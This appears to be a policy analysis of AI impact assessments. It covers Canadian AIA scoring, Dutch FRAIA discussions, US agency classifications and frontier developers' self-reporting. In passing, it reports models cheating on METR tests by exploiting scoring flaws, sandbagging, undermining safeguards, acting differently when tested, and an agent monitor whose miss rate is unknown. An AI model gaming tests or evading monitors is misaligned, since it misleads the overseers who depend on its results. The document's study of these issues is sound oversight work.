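Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested whether such forms suit general-purpose products. In March 2023 they ran an 80-minute exercise with 38 students from a course on AI and society, who worked in teams of three or four. Each team completed one of three assessment templates: the Canadian AIA, one from the US Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's. The students played the roles of a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users.

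Each team assessed one of two imaginary products, both of which used the same AI model to hold lifelike video conversations. The general-purpose product let users choose what sort of character to talk to. The specialised one conducted first interviews with job applicants.

The templates influenced what the students worried about. Five students who had used Microsoft's template named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody who had used another template did. Several who had used the American template became concerned about children, and it was the only template with a question about people under 18. A fixed question can evidently make people notice a harm they would have overlooked, but they may still miss harms that the form has no question about.

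Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot reported under all three templates that parts of the form did not apply to their product, and those using the Canadian AIA were especially likely to say so. Johnson and Heidari think this is because the Canadian form has a section on the end use. One student thought its writers had imagined someone "both creating a model and applying it to a given application domain". Another pointed out that different industries could have entirely different problems, which the form would not pick up.

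This evidence is preliminary. Each combination of template and product had only about six students, and the researchers did not run significance tests. The students also had just a paragraph of information about their product, so they might have struggled with any form. Still, SLM Rijk's staff, professionals working with a real product, reached a similar conclusion when they tried to complete a FRAIA for Copilot.

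### Why a fixed task made systems easier to check

A department that knows exactly how it will use a general-purpose model may still be unable to tell whether the model does the job well. Relins and Birks (2026) try to explain why in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July preprint about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed and presents an argument without new data. Guidance on public-sector AI tells agencies to check accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. Relins and Birks claim that agencies could check these in older systems because developers had to define the task before they could build anything.

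To train software that decides whether two photographs show the same person, developers need examples labelled with the right answers, which also let them count the software's errors. They can then compare error rates for men and women or for ethnic groups, and adjust the training data if there is a gap. They can explain a result, at least roughly, by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. Since the output is just a match or a score, everyone can see what the software contributed and what the officer decided.

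The last premise is that few systems like this existed, because building one took good data, specialists and money. Researchers could keep up, and what they learned about one facial recognition system helped them assess the next.

With a general-purpose model, Relins and Birks argue, each of these checks breaks down:

- **Accuracy:** There is no agreed standard for a correct summary of a witness statement. Every sentence in it may be true, and yet it may leave out the detail that mattered most.
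- **Bias:** If nobody can count errors, nobody can compare error rates. Bias may also lie in the choice of words, as when a model calls one person's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Relins and Birks cite research in which models passed the usual bias tests but still associated race with crime when the researchers tested them indirectly.
- **Explainability:** The model will give a fluent reason for anything it writes, but experiments show that this is often not what produced the answer.
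- **Accountability:** An officer who used to receive a score now receives a persuasive piece of analysis, and can only verify it by doing the analysis again.

A new application takes only a new prompt, so cost no longer limits the number of systems. Safety work, which used to be part of building a system, is now optional. Relins and Birks therefore want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until an independent regulator decides there is enough evidence about specific policing tasks.

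Relins and Birks slightly overstate the contrast with older systems when they write that with narrow AI there was never any question what it meant to be right. A tool that predicts reoffending may have learned from arrest records, which miss some people who reoffend and include some who are innocent. Relins and Birks also admit that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice. Even so, critics could expose those failures partly because they could count the systems' errors, which would be much harder to do with ten thousand free-text summaries.

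### Fixing the task again

Assessors can define a general-purpose model's task separately for each use. Suppose a benefits department wants a model to summarise claimants' employment histories. The department could take 300 old claims, ask experienced officers to list the facts that decided each one, and count how many of those facts the model's summaries leave out. It could also compare the results for claimants who wrote in their second language with the results for those who wrote in their first. This would not catch every fault, but it would give the department an error rate and a measure of bias.

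Relins and Birks largely accept this. They call evaluation methods for specific policing tasks "a concrete and achievable standard", and they oppose using the model first and testing it afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with their stronger claims, such as that there is no established way to build up evidence before deployment. Their argument is more convincing in a weaker form, which is that such tests are possible, but few agencies have the results, and each test may take weeks while a new use can begin in minutes. A new version of the model could also behave differently, and the department would then have to test again.

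Another reply is to restrict the tool so that staff can use it for only one purpose. Relins and Birks reject this too, because they judge a system by its model rather than by the tool built around it. They would treat a whole process as general-purpose if a general-purpose model carried out even one step.

How far a department can check an AI tool depends on the kind of output as well as on the model. A narrow interface doesn't stop a model from inventing or omitting things when it writes summaries. But if a tool can only extract a date of birth from a letter, or sort letters into four categories, its answers are right or wrong, and the department can count the mistakes just as it would with older software.

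Departments may also reply that an officer will review whatever the model writes. Relins and Birks consider this incoherent for analytical work, because a reviewer can only spot the mistakes by knowing the correct analysis, and a reviewer who knows it did not need the model. But checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. If a pay advisor receives a summary with a link to the relevant clause of a collective agreement, reading the clause may take a minute, while finding it might have taken an hour. This review catches clauses that the model invented or misstated, but not clauses it left out, because the summary has no link to them.

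### The Dutch discussion method

Testing each use still requires somebody to think of the uses. A discussion can help, because people who do different jobs know about different uses. The Dutch FRAIA is also a list of questions, but a group answers them together with a moderator.

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes fifteen projects from 2023, facilitated by Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government technology specialists. The standard format takes five hours, usually spread over two or three days. In Utrecht University's version, the moderator introduces each question and explains unfamiliar terms, and one participant types the answer where everyone can see it. The group then corrects the answer until everyone agrees. Some organisations also invited the outside company that had built the algorithm.

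Participants who had been sceptical were pleasantly surprised, often because a colleague from another field had raised something they had not considered. In some projects the group found no effect on fundamental rights but did find an ethical problem so serious that it had to go back to the people responsible. The written questions do not automatically reveal such problems, so a good moderator has to leave room to discuss them.

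The facilitators also reported many difficulties. Organisations often didn't know when an answer was good enough, and they risked treating the FRAIA as a box to tick. Some discussions of data quality or performance stayed abstract because there was no time to examine the algorithm itself. Several outside developers said the sessions took so long that they would have to charge for them. Participants wanted a quick preliminary scan because they could not carry out the full process for every algorithm that might be risky.

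The method probably works somewhat less well than the good reviews suggest. All the organisations had volunteered, and Straatman and colleagues point out that volunteers were less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm. Only one of the fifteen projects concerned generative AI, and it was still unfinished when they wrote their report. Data School (2025), the Utrecht group that helped run the projects, later announced a journal article with lessons from fifteen FRAIA projects. It recommends ways to facilitate the sessions and calls for an informal community where organisations can share practical advice.

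The great advantage of discussing a general-purpose assistant in a group is that participants can bring up uses the question writers did not foresee. An eligibility officer might say, "We already paste claim files into it." But discussion cannot show the group what the model does with those files. And if eight people spend five hours on each use, each assessment takes 40 hours of staff time, which few departments could manage for dozens of uses.

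### How frontier developers look for risks

A frontier developer starts from the harms it fears most and investigates whether its model could contribute to them, because it cannot consult all its future users.

Finding these risks usually begins with threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a harm could come about. For a biological weapon, the developer might list what an attacker would need to learn, obtain and do, and then consider at which steps a model could replace an expert. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes related techniques from other industries. Engineers may work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, or go through a process with prompts such as "no", "more" and "less" to imagine how it could deviate from the plan. These methods suit systems with clear boundaries better than general-purpose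 models, but some researchers are adapting them.

Developers use threat modelling to decide which abilities to look for, and capability evaluations to test whether the model has them. For example, a developer might give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The count can be too low if the testers allow the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a task can also change the result a lot. Even an accurate result doesn't measure risk, which also depends on how many people would want to misuse the ability and what would stop them.

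Developers also use red-teaming, in which people attack the model or try to get it to do something harmful, without following a fixed script. Barrett and colleagues recommend extensive red-teaming to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses that nobody expected. Red-teaming is the closest thing in frontier practice to the open discussion in a FRAIA, except that the testers can try out their ideas on the model. Their findings depend on their skill and time, so the model may still be dangerous even if they find nothing.

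The EU Code of Practice combines these methods. Signatories first list the risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then develop scenarios that show how each risk might lead to harm.

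The Code also covers several sources of risk, which Ziosi and colleagues summarise. Capabilities are what a model can do, and propensities are what it tends to do, such as make things up. Affordances are roughly the tools and access that people give it. Signatories must also consider the model's configuration and the context in which people use it.

All this improves on the Canadian rule for unknown answers. If a developer doesn't know whether its model can break into a computer network, it can test the model. But laboratory tests cannot show how many benefit claimants will lose their income because of a bad summary. Testing fills gaps in what a developer knows about its model, but most of the gaps in the table above remain.

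### Is the list of severe risks a new checklist?

Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities, especially those relevant to weapons of mass destruction and AI research. Some also cover propensities, such as deliberately doing badly in a test or undermining safeguards. The frameworks pay less systematic attention to affordances and context. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once a customer connects it to a payment system, and a developer that tests only the model's abilities could miss that risk.

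There are good reasons to keep the list short. A Canadian official can tick a box in seconds, but a developer may need months of expert work to investigate a single heading such as cyberattacks. With forty headings, most would get only superficial attention. It also makes sense to begin with harms that could kill many people. The EU Code includes an open-ended step for identifying other risks before its four compulsory ones, so a signatory that looks only at those four has not followed the Code. However, the signatory judges which other risks are serious enough to include, and it has little reason to add to its work.

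The short lists tend to leave out harms that don't depend on a dangerous ability. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights. A model does not have to become more capable to describe one ethnic group less favourably than another, and a weak model may well do this more often than a strong one.

Assessments by individual organisations can also miss harms that arise because many organisations use the same model. Barrett and colleagues list correlated bias and correlated failures among the factors that could make harm severe. Suppose a benefits office, a bank and an employer all use one model, and it makes errors about people with gaps in their employment history. The same person could then lose a benefit, a loan and a job because of the same error. Each organisation might complete a careful assessment and find a small, tolerable error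 rate. The developer is in the best position to notice the pattern, but it won't look for it if its framework covers only weapons, hacking and loss of control.

Relins and Birks describe a slower version of this problem. If every officer in a police force uses AI to draft reports and summarise evidence, each use may look unimportant, but together they could change what the force knows and how it makes decisions, without anyone having assessed the combined effect.

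A longer list would help only up to a point. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning by two other researchers that catalogues of AI risks can look more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents have a related weakness, because they contain the cases people reported, which are not necessarily the most common or most serious ones.

Developers could also learn more from the organisations that use their models. Canadian AIAs, for instance, are public and describe real decisions, real clients and the harms officials expect. A developer that read a few dozen of them would learn more about what its customers might do with a model than it could from more brainstorming. At present, the EU's rules for general-purpose models mainly require developers to give information to the organisations that use their models, rather than the reverse.

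### One model, three results

Test results also depend on choices that readers may not know about, even though tests can look more objective than a questionnaire. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses the time horizon as its main measure. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

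A model cheats when it gets a passing result in a way the testers meant to forbid, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting such an attempt as a failure lowers the model's time horizon, although it might have managed the task without cheating, while counting it as a success raises the time horizon without evidence that the model can do the work.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and which one matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A company deciding how much work to hand over to the model should probably look at the lowest, since it wants the work done properly. Somebody worried about losing control of AI should take the cheating itself seriously, because a model that gets around the rules of a test may get around other rules. Readers lose that information if the developer publishes only one number.

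The choice of counting rule could also decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below or far above that limit, depending on the rule. The developer would have to choose the rule before the test and publish it to show that it had not picked the more convenient result.

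## What self-reporting leaves out

METR, an outside organisation, did the counting for GPT-5.6 Sol. In most assessments, the developer or the department does its own.

### Why assessors rely on the party they assess

The party under assessment usually knows most about the system. A benefits department can look up how many refusals claimants overturn on appeal, and it can ask its officers whether they read the whole file or only the summary. On some questions, only that party has evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies like itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that benchmarks are insufficient and adds that information on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy,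 voluntary releases by the companies.

Self-reporting also takes little time compared with outside assessment. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 447 active AI uses in 2025, according to GovExec (2026). One outside assessor who spent a week on each would need almost nine years.

Answering the questions may also make people more careful. Johnson and Heidari's students and some of the Dutch FRAIA teams noticed harms they might otherwise have overlooked. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because people can record a concern on a form without changing what they build.

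Self-reporting can fail in three ways. Suppose a department ticks "little to no impact" for software that recommends refusing benefits. Its officials may not know that some refused claimants lose their homes. They may know, but understate the impact so that they can launch before the end of the financial year. Or they may count only what the software does on its own, and conclude that it has little impact because an officer signs every refusal.

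The completed form looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Officials who don't know the answer need better information. If officials have a reason to understate the risk, more information won't help, and someone with no stake in the launch has to ask the questions. If they have interpreted a vague category in their own favour, the category needs a tighter definition, with examples of what it includes and excludes.

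### What a deployer has to take from its vendor

A department that buys a system instead of building it can often report only what the vendor told it about the system's training data and testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 shows how little a developer may disclose. Its section on training data lists public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data that Anthropic generated itself. It doesn't give the share of each source. Anthropic calls the mix proprietary, and competitors would certainly want to know it. A Canadian department could not work out from the list whether the data represent its French-speaking claimants.

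The test results in the vendor's card cover political even-handedness and a standard set of questions for measuring bias. A department may learn something about the model in general from these results, but they can't show whether it overlooks medical evidence in disability claims. To test that, the developer would need to know the programme's rules and have realistic claims, and it normally has neither.

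Changes to the model are probably the easiest for a deployer to miss. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in its training and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. The finished model also has four "effort" settings, which affect how much it reasons before answering. If a software company built a benefits tool on the model and later lowered the setting to save money, the department would have a different system without the tool's name changing, and would find out only if the company told it or it kept repeating its own tests.

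Information about an AI office assistant may have to pass through two companies, the model's developer and the system's vendor. Either can withhold some of it, as Microsoft did with its measurements of Copilot's reliability.

A department could show this dependence with very little extra work by noting beside each answer who supplied it and whether anyone checked it. "The vendor says the data are representative; we have not tested this" is much more useful than "yes". Readers could then at least see whether most of the answers about the model came from the company selling it.

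### Two high-impact uses out of nearly 450

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses and decide for themselves which uses are "high-impact". The White House memorandum requires a high-impact use to produce output that is a "principal basis" for a decision. Officials may disagree about when an output meets this requirement, and the 2025 inventories suggest that some agencies interpret it much more narrowly than others.

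In the table below, the totals come from GovExec, the high-impact figures from FedScoop, and the figures on types of work from the think tank Brookings. The exception is the total for Homeland Security, which is calculated from Brookings' percentages.

| Agency | AI uses in 2025 | Marked high-impact | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 uses (under 1%) | 20% support health and medical services |
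| NASA | 425 | 1 use (under 1%) | No comparable figure |
| Homeland Security | About 240 | 23% | 36% support law enforcement |
| Justice | 314 | 36% | 54% support law enforcement |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 59% | 45% support health and medical services |

Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact in all, and ExecutiveGov reports that Veterans Affairs accounted for more than 200 of them.

These figures do not prove that HHS or NASA misclassified anything, and FedScoop says it is not clear whether HHS did. Police work often affects people's rights directly, so a high share at Justice is to be expected. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while much of HHS's work is funding research, regulating products and paying for care that others provide. Most of NASA's uses of AI presumably do not affect anyone's benefits or liberty. Agencies may also differ in what they list. Basic and applied research is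 generally exempt unless it aims to create an application for the agency, and FedScoop calls this a murky area. The Department of Commerce left out the high-impact category altogether.

The gap between HHS and Veterans Affairs is still hard to explain entirely by differences in the agencies' work. Brookings counts 89 uses at HHS that support health and medical services. HHS marked only two of all its uses as high-impact, and one of those is a tool for vetting adults who apply to look after unaccompanied children, so almost none of the 89 can have the label. Yet under the White House memorandum, uses with a significant effect on human health and safety are presumed to be high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, told FedScoop that she was surprised not to see more high-impact uses.

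Comparing HHS with its own earlier inventory is more telling, because the department's work stayed broadly the same. In 2024 it labeled four uses as affecting rights or safety, under Biden administration definitions fairly similar to that of "high-impact". None of the four is listed as high-impact in 2025. Three were still in the inventory, and FedScoop could not establish whether the fourth was.

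One of those three is a Palantir system at the Office of Refugee Resettlement. It extracts information about the parents of children whom border officials have separated from their families and checks whether anything is missing. HHS acknowledged that the memorandum presumes such uses to be high-impact, but decided that this one was not, on the grounds that the tool only extracts key data points and its output is not a principal basis for a decision.

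The office gave the same reason for a tool that processes notices about the safety of children who have left its care. The 2024 inventory described a very similar tool that would also recommend which notices staff should handle first, but the 2025 entry does not mention priorities. The inventory does not show whether HHS gave the tool a smaller role, which would be a sensible way to reduce the risk, or only changed the description.

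HHS's interpretation is defensible if a staff member reads every notice in full. But the office had a backlog and too few people, so staff may be tempted to read only what the tool extracted. The person deciding what to do would then never see a sentence about abuse that the tool had missed. The Canadian directive avoids the argument over "principal" because it also covers systems that only support a decision.

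A planned HHS tool called Scholarship Insight seems an even clearer case. It would use generative AI to read scholarship essays and do the "first cut at scoring". An applicant with a low first score could lose the scholarship, even if a person carefully read the remaining essays. HHS did not list this as a use that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact.

HHS also had an incentive to read the category narrowly, because the high-impact label brings extra duties. By early April 2026, agencies had to stop high-impact uses that did not meet those duties, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. Agencies may decide for themselves that a use is an exception to the presumption, but they must keep track of those decisions. A vague category is therefore most dangerous where a strict reading creates more work for whoever applies it. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, so its actual reasons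 are unknown.

Outsiders could test for misclassification by classifying a few hundred entries with the agencies' names removed. If they marked 20 of the HHS uses as high-impact, the department would need to explain its own classifications. But many entries are too vague for this test. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the inventory describes only as "text".

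### What developers report about bias, energy and labour

Anthropic itself ran all the evaluations in the Opus 4.6 system card, except where the card names outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. Frontier developers normally run their own evaluations, which gives them a lot of freedom over what to leave out.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers report about their models' social impact with what outsiders report. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and online rankings. Of the later sources, 211 came from outsiders alone, 17 came from developers alone, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

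The researchers checked each report for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They gave a report 0 on a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little detail about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reporting averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64, with developers scoring lower on all seven subjects.

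This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers searched for outside papers on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper written to measure bias will explain how it did so, whereas a developer's general report gets a zero for every subject it skips. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a bad test with a full description could earn a 3. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so their results can't be applied to developers' reporting on severe risks.

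The changes over time are better evidence of a motive. The four models from the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 for environmental cost, but the eleven from the third quarter of 2025 averaged only 0.18. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Developers had already reported on these subjects, so ignorance is not a convincing explanation.

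In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models, and some gave reasons for what they leave out. One company representative called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies report nothing on the environment because they do not want to look bad. A third, more innocent reason was that some subjects lack good methods, which take a lot of time to develop. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common each reason is, but people in the industry rarely admit to the first two.

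Outsiders can make up for some of these omissions. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows whom it hired to label data, for which tasks and on what terms. Only about 8% of developers' release reports covered this labour, and outsiders reported almost nothing on it.

Competition does not fully explain the gaps in reporting either. Government organisations that build their own models averaged 0.36 at release, compared with 0.56 for companies. An organisation with nothing to sell may still disclose very little if nobody requires more.

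### A threshold judgement and 16 employees

Developers test more thoroughly for severe risks, but these tests can stop being useful just when a decision becomes difficult, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Under Anthropic's framework, a model crosses the AI R&D-4 capability threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The concern is that such a model could make AI development too fast for people to control. Anthropic had set cutoff scores on its automated tests, and if a model scored below them, the company could easily conclude that it had not crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those cutoffs, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

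According to the card, none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools. A second internal team criticised the findings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided the model had not crossed the threshold.

METR later examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", with a probability below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, even though a 45% chance of crossing a safety threshold is not reassuring.

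Five of the 16 initially chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more sceptical on reflection. The system card disclosed this. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

One-sided follow-up distorts a survey even without pressure. If five people misunderstood the question and answered too high, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it and answered too low. Anthropic could have found them only by asking everyone again.

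One of the five participants never answered the question directly, but Anthropic wrote in its summary of the survey that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) treated this as a significant error because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The wording may have influenced the employees too. They read in the survey's title and opening that their answers would help rule the next safety level in or out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an option for probabilities below 1% or letting participants enter any percentage.

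METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, since its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is. lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes another set of estimates from the Opus 4.6 card, in which Anthropic staff put the model's productivity boost at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

Anthropic was probably still right about the threshold. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this view on other evidence, including its own tests and several months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. If METR had had only Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without entirely replacing researchers, for instance by doing all the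 engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

The automated test results were also uncertain. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance on one test when Anthropic gave it an experimental set of supporting tools. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A developer can therefore report every result honestly and still underestimate what its model can do.

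### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure of the same subject, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from under 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above and found none at AL5.

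The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which worked from internal records such as Slack messages. This has advantages over a staff survey, because a model can go through far more records than 16 people can remember and the company can repeat the exercise regularly to see a trend. But the records may leave out the hour a researcher spent thinking about what to try, even if they show every step an AI agent took. If a newer version of Claude does the rating next year, part of any change in the ratings could come from the change of model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

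It is unclear whether Anthropic would want the index to be too high or too low. A high figure is good advertising for Claude and supports chief executive Dario Amodei's case for slowing frontier development, but it also suggests that the company is nearing a threshold that would bring it more duties. The February figure of under 1% fits the staff survey's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both came from Anthropic.

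The best check would be to have people outside the company rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the index too, with validation by third parties. But the public may not see the evidence that outsiders are given. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

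Anthropic's figures on oversight are harder to interpret than the index. According to Mint, Anthropic's automatic monitor examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. This low rate could mean that the agents almost always behaved well or that the monitor missed most of their bad actions. It would be easier to interpret alongside the results of a test in which Anthropic planted known bad actions and counted how many the monitor caught.

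Still, published numbers let outsiders draw their own conclusions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree and can say exactly which assumption they reject, which would not be possible with a statement such as "none of the participants believed".

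### Developers and agencies compared

For severe risks, the leading developers support their reports with better evidence than agencies do. The Opus 4.6 card is more than 200 pages long. It includes test results, methods and some unwelcome findings, as well as the five awkward survey answers that METR later criticised. An entry in a US inventory may have only a few sentences and a label. Canadian AIAs give more detail, but a department can get its score by ticking boxes without testing anything.

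Developers are worse at reporting everyday harms. They see little of what happens to their customers' clients, and Reuel and colleagues' results suggest that they often publish little even about effects they could measure.

Developers also have stronger reasons than agencies to understate a severe risk, because they face competition and admitting that a model has crossed a threshold may force them to pay for tighter security or postpone a product. The temptation is greatest when a model is close to the threshold and tests can no longer settle whether it has crossed, because an optimistic conclusion is then easy to defend. Anthropic was in this position when it had to rely on the 16 employees.

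Anthropic did take one precaution against this. After its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard that applies above the AI R&D-4 threshold. The promise applies whether or not Anthropic judges that a model has crossed the threshold, so the company has less to gain from concluding that it hasn't. US agencies could do something similar for uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, by completing the impact assessment before deciding whether the label applies.

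## Setting the risk level

Once officials have answered the Canadian questionnaire, the tool adds up points and converts the total into one of four levels. Frontier developers mostly set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability instead of adding up points. Crossing one threshold is enough for the stronger classification, even if the model is harmless in every other respect. Before either kind of assessment starts, somebody has to decide which models need one, and legislators have mostly done this by counting the computing operations used in training.

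### How the Canadian score works

The Government of Canada's scoring rules of 28 May 2026 assign up to 169 points across 65 risk questions in six areas and up to 77 points across 41 mitigation questions.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
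| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

Each answer that counts towards the score has a fixed weight. In the Government of Canada's example for people who want to edit the tool's code, "yes" is worth three points and "no" is worth none. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the Treasury Board officials in charge of the tool. Their team sets the points for each question by judging how important it is compared with the others.

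The risk points add up to the raw impact score. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score only if a department has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points. The result is the current score. A project is at Level I if its current score is no more than 25% of the maximum, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV at 76% or more.

In points, Level I ends at 42, Level II runs from 44 to 84, Level III from 87 to 126, and Level IV starts at 129. The scores 43, 85, 86, 127 and 128 fall into the gaps between the published percentages, and the rules include no instructions for rounding them. Few projects will get one of these scores, but a department whose project does cannot tell from the rules which level applies.

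Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction. With 61 points it gets no deduction, and once it has 62, further measures do not improve the score. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consults nobody can still earn up to 67 and get the full deduction.

A project with a raw score of 90, or 53%, is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Mitigation can also lower a project from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is from 129 to 149, which covers just over half of the Level IV range.

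### Which score sets the level

The official rules do not explicitly state whether the tool compares the raw score or the current score with the brackets. They also say that implementing mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", which seems to contradict the deduction.

The statement and the deduction probably do not contradict each other. The statement concerns measures that the directive requires once a project has its level, such as expert review. A department cannot lower a project from Level III to Level II just by arranging the review that Level III requires. It would have to complete a new assessment. The deduction applies to measures that the department reports in the questionnaire, before the project has a level.

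The current score is therefore much more likely to set the level, since the deduction would otherwise have no effect. The Government of Canada's description of the code refers to an assessment that combines the raw and mitigation scores, and Johnson and Heidari write that the tool combines the two to sort systems into levels. This is still an inference, because none of these descriptions is the scoring code itself. Anyone could check it by filling in the public online form with answers that put the raw score slightly above 50% and the mitigation score above 80%.

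If the current score does set the level, another weakness of the deduction is that the mitigation measures need not relate to the risks. A department might earn the last mitigation points it needs for the deduction by publishing how it handles outdated data. The tool would then take 15% off the whole raw score, including the points for a decision that nobody can reverse. A flat deduction encourages the kind of assessment that *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) warns against, which outlines the affected rights and proposes some measures without evidence that the measures reduce those particular risks.

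### The assistant for the pay backlog

The prototype assistant for the federal pay backlog is a real example of how the points add up. It collects information about a pay case, compares it with collective agreements and official procedures, and recommends an action to a compensation agent, who decides. The department planned to begin with "acting" cases more than a year old, in which an employee temporarily fills a different post.

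Public Services and Procurement Canada assessed the assistant with version 0.10.0 of the tool, which predates the current scoring rules. The assistant received a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 38 and a current score of 46, which put it at Level II. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists the record as released in April 2024 and last changed in March 2025.

These numbers fit an earlier version of the Government of Canada's scoring page, with maximums of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The department needed 37 mitigation points for the 15% deduction and had 38, so the assistant's risk score fell from 54 to 46 (45.9 before rounding). Both scores are in Level II, at 43% and 37% of the maximum, so this case can't be used to determine which one sets the level.

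Of the 54 raw points, 31 came from the questions about data, 15 from those about impact and 8 from those about the project. The assistant got four points each for using several data sources, taking input from a connected device, linking to other IT systems and analysing images or videos. Those 16 points were more than it got for all the questions about how a decision could affect people.

Some of the answers about people are strange. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, which added two points to the risk score. It explained that compensation agents would have less repetitive work, feel less stress and enjoy their jobs more, so a benefit to staff raised the score. For economic interests, it chose "little to no impact" and explained that the tool could save money and resolve more cases. Under that heading, it did not discuss what would happen to someone whose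 pay was wrong because an agent had followed a bad recommendation.

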